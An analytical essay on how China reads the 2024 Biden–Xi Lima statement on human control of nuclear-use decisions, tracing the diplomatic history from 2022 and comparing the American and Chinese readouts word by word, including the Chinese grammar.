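# How China reads the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

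## The Lima statement and the background needed to read it

When President Joe Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. The English text of the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the verb "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The presidents signed nothing and their governments issued no joint document, so "the Lima statement" refers to one sentence in each government's account of the meeting.

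The Lima sentence does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), but both governments placed it in their paragraph on AI, next to a reference to their talks on the subject, and readers usually take it as a promise about AI. It was more precise than China's earlier wording. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that earlier Chinese papers on military AI asked for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without specifying which ones. Saalman calls the Lima sentence a "joint statement", but no such document exists.

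### What a readout is

A readout is a government's own published summary of a diplomatic meeting. The government's officials choose what to include and do not need the other side's approval, so the two Lima readouts differ. The White House wrote that Biden opposed any unilateral change to the status quo over Taiwan and called for an end to destabilising Chinese military activity around the island. In the Chinese readout, Biden told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, and the complaint about military activity does not appear. Both may accurately report parts of the same conversation.

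Some passages in the two texts match, including the sentence on nuclear weapons and a list of seven principles for the relationship, which the Chinese ministry describes as common understandings. Because the texts otherwise differ, diplomats probably agreed on the wording of these passages beforehand.

Foreign analysts read Chinese readouts word by word because Beijing publishes little about its nuclear forces and its officials repeat fixed formulas for years, so a changed noun or a missing clause may be the only public sign of a changed position. Saalman's survey, for example, traces the Chinese wording from "relevant weapon systems" in 2021, to nuclear weapons in Lima, and back to the general phrase in a government white paper of November 2025. She takes the return to the general phrase as one sign that China's posture is open to change. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because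 China could use a general phrase in a paper on all of arms control without withdrawing the specific one. Translation makes close reading harder, since an English verb may reflect a translator's habit. Analysts can also compare the main readout with a longer Chinese account of the Lima meeting, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson's overview of 17 November.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. The process can be divided into six steps: warning, assessment, options, decision, transmission and launch. In practice the steps overlap, and in a crisis all six might have to be completed in minutes.

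Warning comes from radars and from satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and China has been building both. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, by Richter and Tom in the journal *China Brief*, describes Chinese military research that uses machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) to combine readings from many sensors and tell a real missile from a false alarm.

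At the assessment step, officers judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The American military applies a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two physically different sources, in practice satellites and radar, must both confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. Software that fuses all the sensor data into one verdict can weaken such a rule, because the officer may no longer be able to see whether the radar and the satellite agreed independently. Richter and Tom, both students at Berkeley, conclude that China probably lacks such a rule. They infer this largely from the emphasis of Chinese technical journals and the scarcity of public discussion, and concede that outsiders cannot be highly confident about so secret a system.

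Staff then prepare options for which weapons to use, against which targets, and when. The worry at this stage is what a leader gets to see. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias).

The decision is the act of authorising a nuclear strike or refusing to. Transmission then carries the order to the forces. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes an automated network that lets China's top leaders skip levels in the chain of command and reach units directly. This automation speeds up the delivery of an order that a person has given. Crews then launch the missiles, and AI could take over some of this work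 too. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, finds that Chinese analysts are following other nuclear powers' efforts to develop more autonomous missile launchers.

The Lima statement concerns human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose that software classifies a cluster of readings as forty incoming missiles, assigns this high confidence and proposes three responses, and that a president with six minutes to decide picks one. A human being has made the decision, but the wording does not settle whether he controlled it. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that publishes *China Brief*, made the same point in general terms in a 2025 analysis, which noted that there are many ways to build AI into the chain, from processing early-warning data to targeting, while keeping people in the decision.

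US domestic policy covers more than the Lima statement. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reported that a framework the Biden administration released in October 2024 prohibits federal agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and options before a decision, and "executing" covers transmission and launch after it. The Lima sentence contains neither word. Liang still wrote that Biden and Xi had renewed their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle, and Richter and Tom use the same American phrase for what the two leaders affirmed. Readers who knew the sentence only through such paraphrases would think Xi had affirmed more than his ministry published.

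It is hard to establish how much AI is already used in nuclear command, because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that the working assumption is that it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. That would mean AI is largely not used for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

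### China's nuclear forces in brief

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. SIPRI's estimate a year earlier was roughly 600, but the two estimates share lead authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. China has never disclosed the number. The total American arsenal was 5,177 warheads, according to SIPRI figures reported by Breaking Defense (2025). The US Department of Defense expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider growth on that scale feasible but uncertain. Even their current estimate assumes that China has made a significant number of warheads for missiles it has not finished deploying.

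Control over these weapons is political and highly centralised in the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's highest military body, which Xi chairs. In its April 2026 national report to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government said its nuclear forces stay at a "moderate level of alert" in normal times, move to a higher level on the Commission's order when a nuclear threat appears, and strike back if an attack comes. Cunningham ranks the leaders' strict control over alerting and use as the system's first priority, ahead of its ability to survive an attack. Research that Saalman cites suggests that a launch order would probably go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

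In peacetime China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi is unlikely to hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances, given his purge of senior officers, including the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. They also describe six successive alert stages that outside analysts have reconstructed. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once formal orders arrive. At the fifth, a preparatory order gives the precise timing. The formal order to fire comes at the sixth. The decision to use nuclear weapons may therefore be less of a single event than the Lima sentence implies, because earlier orders do much to make a launch possible.

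China has declared a policy of no first use, meaning that it will never use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has attacked it with them first. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the white paper already mentioned, repeats the pledge. Outsiders doubt how far it would hold. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons strike its nuclear forces, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the party's survival. Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

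The pledge matters for the Lima statement because, if China uses nuclear weapons only in reply, its leaders must first decide whether it has been attacked. If they wait until warheads have exploded on Chinese territory, there is little doubt. But China appears to be moving towards what its strategists call an early-warning counterstrike, in which it would launch after its sensors detect incoming missiles and before those missiles land. The leaders would then be acting on the output of the warning and assessment steps, which is where Chinese researchers are most interested in using AI.

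The evidence for the shift is substantial but contested. The Pentagon points to hundreds of new silos for missiles that crews can fire quickly, to early-warning satellites that probably numbered five by early 2025, and to exercises that rehearse launching on warning. In one drill in November 2021, a battalion was told that a strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered it to fire on the spot. The Chinese report on the drill did not make clear whether the battalion had a nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues reply that none of this proves a formal change of posture, and that China may simply want to be able to disperse its forces and launch rapidly in a crisis.

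### Promises, treaties and two kinds of transparency

A treaty creates legal duties and often includes verification, which lets each side check that the other complies. New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, did both. Kristensen and Korda note that its declarations gave researchers official figures on both countries' deployed forces, and that the figures stopped when the treaty expired without a replacement in February 2026. A political commitment is a public undertaking by leaders that creates no legal duty and has no procedure for checking compliance. The Lima statement is a political commitment, as is China's no-first-use pledge, which Beijing has repeated for decades. The pledge suggests that political commitments can still have some effect. States plan around them to some extent, and leaders face some consequences for reversing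 them in public.

The Lima statement lacks detail. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. He would start with a formal, ideally binding, commitment by the major nuclear powers. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* similarly finds that states generally agree that human control matters but have no common view of what it means or how to put it into practice.

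A government can also be transparent about its intentions, by telling others what its weapons are for and when it would use them, or about its capabilities, by disclosing how many weapons it has, where they are and how they work. Chinese officials have long put intentions first. In an official text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), Beijing holds that openness should be voluntary and should take account of each country's security, and it presents no first use as "the most practical measure" of transparency. In this sense, a state can be transparent without publishing any numbers. Three days after the national report was submitted, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described China's nuclear policy as responsible, consistent and transparent (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference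 on April 20, 2026*, 2026).

Western analysts tend to use the word in the other sense. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected the November 2025 white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail on China's arsenal and strategic thinking. China has made small exceptions to its reticence, such as notifying Washington and Paris before it test-launched a long-range missile in September 2024. But it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

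Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has written that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy, Semafor reported in May 2026. Because of this secrecy, Chinese scholars who interpret the Lima statement may know the diplomatic language well but know very little about the command system.

The sentence is a declaration of intention by Beijing's own categories. It states who would decide to use nuclear weapons but does not cover the sensors, software or staff work behind that decision. American officials had been asking China to agree for more than a year, even though such a limited declaration should have been easy to accept. Why did Xi accept it in Lima, from a president with two months left in office? What does it commit China to, and which steps before and after the decision does it leave open? Why have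 the two governments added no definitions, rules or checks since?

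## American proposals and Chinese reluctance, 2022 to October 2024

The wording that Washington wanted Beijing to accept dates from 2022, and China had no part in drafting it. That June, the British government promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. It encouraged other nuclear-armed states to do the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. On 29 July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for that summer's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The sentence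 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima omits "informing and executing", so it is a narrower commitment.

The three governments called this long-standing policy, so it required no change from them. They also listed it among measures that the conference might endorse, which made China one of the states they were addressing. But the same paper contained much that Beijing was unlikely to endorse. The three governments condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, called for moratoriums on producing fissile material for weapons, and encouraged other states to publish information on nuclear doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans. China had been willing to make a joint political commitment only months earlier, in January 2022, when Xi and the leaders of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

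In February 2023 the United States presented the human-control clause to a wider audience by including it in a Political Declaration on military AI, launched in The Hague. The declaration is a non-binding list of principles that any state may endorse. By mid-November, 45 other countries had endorsed it but China had not, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

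### What China's own papers covered

China had published two papers by then, and neither mentions nuclear weapons. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the first in December 2021 to a United Nations conference in Geneva that was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Zhao 2021, *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*). The venue partly explains the omission, since the convention deals with conventional arms.

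In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for "relevant weapon systems" to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time and bearing final responsibility. It came closest to nuclear matters when it asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI or to damage the global strategic balance. These terms come from nuclear deterrence, but the ministry was worried about what a country with a lead in AI might do to others, and it did not discuss who gives a launch order. It also objected to "overstretching the notion of national security", China's usual complaint about American export controls.

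China gave up little by supporting human control in these general terms. Breaking Defense noted that Beijing defines an autonomous weapon very narrowly, as one that has no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once it is running. China could therefore favour a ban on such weapons while developing nearly everything that other governments would call autonomous.

Xi announced the second paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme. It has one sentence on military AI, in which China urges all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. The phrase "under human control" appears, but in a passage on how research bodies should build trustworthy AI. In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*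 (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, as lead author, which may explain why the text covers military AI so briefly.

By the autumn of 2023, China had a general principle of human control over weapons that seemed to cover nuclear weapons, but it had never said so explicitly. American officials and experts thought that saying so might be a small step.

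### The pledge that did not come at Woodside

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on Wednesday 15 November 2023. The previous weekend, Patrick, Magnier and Wang had reported in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post (*Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*) that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. They cited two unnamed sources.

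Matt Murray, the American official responsible for that week's Asia-Pacific summit, told reporters that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. The day before the meeting, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) forecast a channel for discussion but no firmer commitment. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that neither country was likely to give up drones, and that a nuclear pledge was more plausible. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, was more hopeful. He called a nuclear agreement "the lowest-hanging fruit", reasoning that nobody wants machines in charge of nuclear weapons.

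The presidents agreed only that experts from both governments would meet to discuss the risks and safety of AI. Huang and colleagues noted that the American readout referred to the risks of advanced AI systems, while the Chinese one only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation. The two sides did not set up formal discussions on nuclear command. Biden's aides told the New York Times, as quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, that national security adviser Jake Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

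Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, gave several possible reasons for the failure. The two countries had rarely discussed military AI. The United States had already made the commitment itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a published statement of nuclear policy, so it had nothing new to offer in return for a Chinese promise. Beijing may also have valued the idea less just because a rival proposed it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. These are outside guesses about Chinese thinking, but the second fits the next meeting, where Chinese officials repeatedly raised relief from export controls, something Washington could have given them.

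Two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the United Nations that Washington had removed the nuclear clause from its Political Declaration. She said that the subject needed much more discussion and that the clause might have become a "stumbling block" for states otherwise ready to endorse the text. She did not name the states that objected. The removal also somewhat weakened the American request, because Washington was now asking Xi for a promise it had stopped asking of the declaration's supporters.

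In January 2024, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing discussed the deletion in an article that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They attributed it to the sensitivity of strategic forces, the spread of AI through all kinds of systems, and the difficulty of inspection. Jenkins had given none of these reasons, so their explanation is better evidence of how Chinese scholars saw the obstacles than of why the Americans retreated. Wang and Zhu thought the major AI powers were unlikely to agree soon on arms control for AI in strategic decision-making. They advised the two governments to begin with easier subjects, such as identifying AI-generated video and fighting crime and terrorism.

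The language of American diplomacy was another difficulty. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, told Breaking Defense that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it regards responsibility as a politically charged concept without objective content. Yet China used the word in its own 2021 and 2023 papers. It probably objected to letting Washington decide what counts as responsible.

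On 30 November a journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry about reports that the two countries might agree to limit unsupervised military AI. Wu Qian, its spokesman, cited Xi's initiative and China's papers at the United Nations, then said that relevant weapon systems must always remain under human control. *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, published in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, gives his words in Chinese and English. Wu did not mention nuclear weapons, though the question gave him an easy chance to, and kept to the 2021 wording.

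### The Geneva talks

The expert meeting promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. At the start of that month, Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* covered Washington's public request. The day before the talks, TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) described American pressure on both China and Russia to guarantee that only humans would decide on nuclear use. American officials also said that Washington's own policies were not up for negotiation, which ruled out a trade over export controls before the talks began.

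The talks lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side. The Japan Times (2024) reported that both delegations stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares such as a computer-triggered nuclear war. Neither official account mentions such a wish. The American account, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), contains only one pointed remark, about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), records a stern protest against American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI sector and a preference for the United Nations as the main forum for global rules.

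The participant lists suggest that nobody at the meeting could have settled a nuclear question. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry, and the Chinese list included no one from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's nuclear weapons.

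Four people who attended described a frustrating day in which the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned quickly to export controls, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan told the paper that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought the Chinese found talk of extreme AI risks abstract because their companies were concentrating on practical applications. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that Chinese officials were as indifferent or as ignorant as they claimed.

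These recollections all come from the American side, and they concern AI escaping human control in general, a much broader and more speculative worry than who authorises a nuclear strike. A Chinese official could have thought such an escape far-fetched and still agreed that humans should authorise any nuclear strike.

### Beijing suspends arms control talks

Nuclear diplomacy between the two governments was meanwhile coming to a halt. They had held official arms control talks in November 2023, shortly before Woodside, after Beijing had long resisted them. By May 2024 a State Department spokesperson complained that China had "declined a follow-on meeting" and had not responded substantively to American ideas, as Asia Financial reported.

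On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China was putting off discussion of a new round of consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. He said continued American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged political trust and spoiled the atmosphere for such talks, and that the responsibility lay entirely with the United States.

The stated reason, American arms sales to Taiwan, is probably sincere, since Beijing reacts more sharply to Taiwan than to any other issue, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The United States has sold arms to the island for decades, and those sales had not prevented the meeting in November 2023. Talks had also stalled at least two months before Lin spoke. Isaac Kardon, with Huang and Sheehan, described a similar pattern in military contacts, which Beijing withholds to show displeasure over something else and later offers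 to resume as a concession.

The effort to get a statement on human control continued after the suspension, presumably because it did not depend on the arms control consultations. In an interview with PBS, Sullivan described a series of high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart in which they prepared the proposal for AI talks that went to the two presidents. The conversation with Wang Yi that began after Woodside let Sullivan raise the statement on nuclear weapons without a formal weapons negotiation. In the summer of 2024, however, China still refused to limit decisions on nuclear use to humans, according to a White House disclosure reported in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Tarun Chhabra, one of the American co-chairs in Geneva, said publicly that every country should sign up to the principle of human control.

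### The refusal in Seoul

In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). On 10 September about 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint for Action. China sent a delegation but did not adopt the document.

News reports treated this as a refusal to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, typified by Fortune's headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The document contains no such ban, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that it is not legally binding. AFP and GZERO Media also shortened the nuclear passage with an ellipsis, making it seem to cover every action "concerning nuclear weapons employment". The full text in REAIM (2024) is more exact, and the fifth of its twenty paragraphs calls human control and involvement "especially crucial" for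 all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use.

The Seoul clause copies the July 2022 clause almost word for word, adding only that it does not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. In Seoul, China therefore declined a formula that three Western nuclear powers had written without China two years earlier.

The nuclear clause was a likely obstacle to China's endorsement of the Blueprint, because the White House's disclosures over the summer show that China was turning down the same idea in private. But its role in the refusal is less certain than the headlines suggest. The clause takes up half of one paragraph. The Blueprint also refers favourably to the American Political Declaration, which China had refused to join, and includes passages on capacity-building for developing countries, which Beijing normally welcomes. GZERO Media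 reported no Chinese explanation.

Nine weeks after Seoul, Xi accepted the shorter Lima sentence. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he replied, "I can't speak to their decision-making", and referred the reporter to the Chinese (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asked a second question, about whether Beijing's position had moved during the negotiation, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

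China had earlier refused to make any statement, so agreeing to one was a clear change of position. The United States also compromised by accepting a narrower sentence than the one it had promoted since 2022. The part it gave up concerned the stages where AI is most likely to be useful. Sullivan did not say which side proposed the shorter wording.

### Sullivan's account and the Chinese record

Sullivan (2026) later wrote, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He disputed that it was an easy win, arguing that no agreement with the Chinese government on a serious security matter is easy. One obstacle, he wrote, was that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. The other was that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral statement would visibly separate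 China's position from Russia's.

This account comes from a man describing his own achievement while arguing for more diplomacy of the same kind, and a difficult negotiation makes the result look more valuable. Other sources support some of it. "More than a year" puts the start of the talks before Woodside, which is consistent with press reports from November 2023. Sheehan also told Semafor at the time that he had heard American diplomats had approached China about military AI at various points and felt "burned" by the lack of serious engagement.

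The claim about Russia rests mostly on Sullivan's word. It is plausible, because China values its partnership with Moscow and the three-power paper of 2022 was openly hostile to Russia. But Beijing does not always follow Moscow on military AI. In a United Nations vote on autonomous weapons in November 2023, Russia was one of five countries to vote against and China was one of eight to abstain, Breaking Defense reported. Abstaining is a much smaller gesture than taking a joint position with the American president, but the vote suggests that Beijing weighed Russian opposition without treating it as a veto.

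The Chinese texts from these months do not describe the negotiation over the nuclear sentence, and none mentions Russia as a reason for caution. They show the distrust that Sullivan describes, but they blame Washington. In Geneva the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions, and in July Lin Jian blamed arms sales. Geopolitechs reported a widespread view in China that Washington promotes arms control for autonomous weapons while pressing ahead with its own military AI, and that it might abandon any treaty it signed, citing the Trump administration's withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia. The newsletter also suggested that China was being deliberately ambiguous, which let it appear peaceful and press for limits on more advanced American weapons while it developed its own. If both descriptions are right, Beijing had reasons to delay that had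 little to do with whether it wanted AI near its nuclear weapons.

### Was Lima the first time?

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that this was the first time "the U.S. and the PRC" had made the statement, meaning the two countries together. National Public Radio, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2024), went further and said China had never made the statement before. Only the second claim depends on China's earlier record.

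That record mostly supports the stronger claim, that Lima was China's first explicit statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The 2021 position paper, Xi's 2023 initiative, Wu Qian's answer in November 2023 and the Chinese account of the Geneva talks all omit nuclear weapons, although Wu's questioner had practically invited him to mention them. American officials were still reporting a Chinese refusal in mid-2024. Experts who spoke to GZERO Media that year said that Beijing had signalled to the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements about nuclear decisions. A single sentence in one of China's many statements to United Nations disarmament bodies or NPT meetings would disprove the claim, so it is safer to call Lima the first known explicit Chinese statement.

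China's call since 2021 for human control of "relevant weapon systems" does not clearly show that it had already accepted the Lima principle, although a Chinese diplomat could argue that it did, since nuclear weapons are weapon systems. China introduced the phrase at a conference on conventional arms and never said which systems were relevant. The phrase also concerns control of the weapon, whereas the Lima sentence concerns control of the decision to use it. A missile that its crew can stop at any moment would satisfy the 2021 wording even if software had recommended the launch and an officer had approved it without question.

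## The official texts of 16 and 17 November 2024 compared

The two governments published at least five accounts of what the presidents said in Lima about AI and nuclear weapons. The White House issued its readout on 16 November. On the same date, Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua filed the main Chinese-language readout from Lima. The English version by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs follows it paragraph by paragraph and is timestamped 08:28 on 17 November. At 09:55 the Chinese government's English website posted a two-sentence item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). The ministry published the last account, its spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), at 12:04.

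If these are Beijing times, the ministry's English readout appeared at about 7:30 p.m. in Lima, a few hours after the meeting, and the overview appeared shortly after 11 p.m. The pages label the times "Updated", so the times may be those of later edits.

The American paragraph on AI makes four points, and the table shows what each text does with them.

| Text | AI risk and safety | Cooperation and AI for good | Human control over the nuclear decision | Military AI |
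|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Present, after "affirmed" | Present, after "affirmed" | Present, after "stressed": "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Han and Yang, in Chinese | Absent | Present, after 确认 ("affirmed") | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, with no reporting verb of its own | Absent |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, English readout | Absent | Present, after "affirmed" | Present, after "stressed" | Absent |
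| Xinhua, short English item | Absent | Present, after "affirmed" | Present, after "stressed", with "instead of AI" added | Absent |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, overview | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" | Present, after "affirmed" | Present, after "affirmed" | Present, after "stressed": "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

### The two missing lines

The main Chinese readout omits the lines on AI risk and on prudent military AI, in both Chinese and English, and the ministry did not add them to it later. The overview contains both, in the same order as the American text, and places them among the "common understandings" of the meeting, ahead of a separate passage on differences over Taiwan, trade and other subjects. The newsletter Pekingnology printed the two main readouts without the overview in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), so anyone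 who compares only those two texts will conclude that Beijing dropped the lines entirely.

The overview gives no reason for the additions. The spokesperson only mentions that China has released a readout and offers to share more of the context. The ministry may have planned both a short and a long text, or someone may have noticed the omissions and asked for a correction. The page times fit either explanation.

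Both of the lines Beijing cut restate its own policy, so it is unlikely to have cut them because it disagreed. The Chinese text of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, reproduced in the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), calls on countries to work together to guard against risks and to keep making AI safer, and uses the phrase 慎重负责 ("prudent and responsible") for military AI. Wu Qian of China's Ministry of National Defense repeated the phrase six weeks later, in an answer recorded in the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023).

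The overview's line on military AI is close to this stock language. The White House text refers to how the two countries develop the technology, while the overview refers to a prudent and responsible "attitude" (态度), the noun Wu had used. Both governments' Lima versions are narrower than what Beijing had asked of all countries in 2023. The initiative and Wu's answer covered developing and using military AI (研发和使用), while the Lima versions cover only developing it.

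The omission more likely occurred because Xinhua's editors selected what suited the main message. They gave AI a single sentence and kept the parts about cooperation and shared benefit. Xi's speech to the Asia-Pacific summit that morning, which the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao reprinted as *共担时代责任 共促亚太发展* (2024), roughly "Shouldering our era's responsibilities together, promoting Asia-Pacific development together", took the same approach. He listed AI among the frontier fields in which the region should cooperate more, and called for an open and non-discriminatory environment for innovation, which in Chinese diplomacy is usually a complaint about American export controls. A sentence about AI risk would have fitted this message less well.

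The editors nevertheless kept the nuclear clause, the only new commitment in the paragraph. Chinese newspapers printed it, and Wenhui Bao's version of 18 November is identical to the one from Lima. If Beijing had wanted to hide a concession from Chinese readers, it would have cut this clause.

### "Affirmed", "stressed" and a missing verb

The overview's verbs match the American ones on both the nuclear decision and military AI. Only the ministry's earlier English readout and the short Xinhua item use "stressed" in the nuclear sentence.

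The difference does not show that Beijing preferred one verb to the other, because the Chinese readout has no reporting verb at this point. Its AI passage is a single sentence. It opens with 认为 ("consider" or "believe"), which introduces the dialogue on AI and the UN resolutions that the two countries co-sponsored. 确认 ("affirm") then introduces the need for international cooperation and for AI that benefits everyone. After another comma, the nuclear clause begins directly with 应 ("should").

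A Chinese reader can attach that last clause to either verb, so the presidents either affirmed or considered that humans should keep control. Both readings report a view that the two men share, and neither includes the idea of stressing. The ordinary Chinese word for that is 强调, which the ministry's translators render as "stressed". The readout uses it several times for Xi's own remarks but not in the AI sentence. The translator split the long sentence into four English ones and probably added "stressed" because the last one needed a subject and a verb.

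The ministry's English translation is also loose elsewhere. In Chinese, Xi says that "we" guided the two teams' work, while the English has "the two Presidents". The Chinese sentence on AI refers to dialogue on AI governance (人工智能治理), and the English only to dialogue on AI. Even copies of the same English text differ. The ministry's page has "AI for good for all", but Pekingnology's copy has "AI for good and for all", so either the ministry edited its page or the newsletter tidied the phrase. Because the wording varies this much in passages that nobody disputes, a changed verb in the nuclear sentence is weak evidence of a changed position.

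This comparison uses the ministry's English text, so the overview's "affirmed" may also be a translator's choice. The match with the American text would be firmer if the Chinese original had 确认 directly before the nuclear clause.

The versions use different verbs, but more importantly, none of them contains "pledge", "commit" or "will". The English texts refer to "the need to" maintain human control, and the Chinese texts use 应 ("should"). None specifies who must maintain it. In Chinese treaties 应 can have the force of "shall", but in a news report, after "consider" or "affirm", it expresses an opinion about what is right. By contrast, the three Western nuclear powers wrote their 2022 text as an undertaking about their own conduct.

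"Maintain" (维持) also implies that humans already control the decision, so the presidents could endorse human control without announcing a change in either country's procedures.

### Two ways to read the Chinese clause

The Chinese wording of the Lima statement is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. In order, its parts mean "should", "maintain", "by humans control", "nuclear weapons use" and "decision". The particle 的, just before the last word, attaches a description to the noun after it. The grammar leaves unclear how much of the clause belongs to that description.

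If only "nuclear weapons use" describes the decision, the clause means the two sides should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If everything after "maintain" describes it, the clause means they should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading is plausible because 维持 ("maintain") often takes a ruling as its object, as when a Chinese appeal court upholds the original judgment (维持原判).

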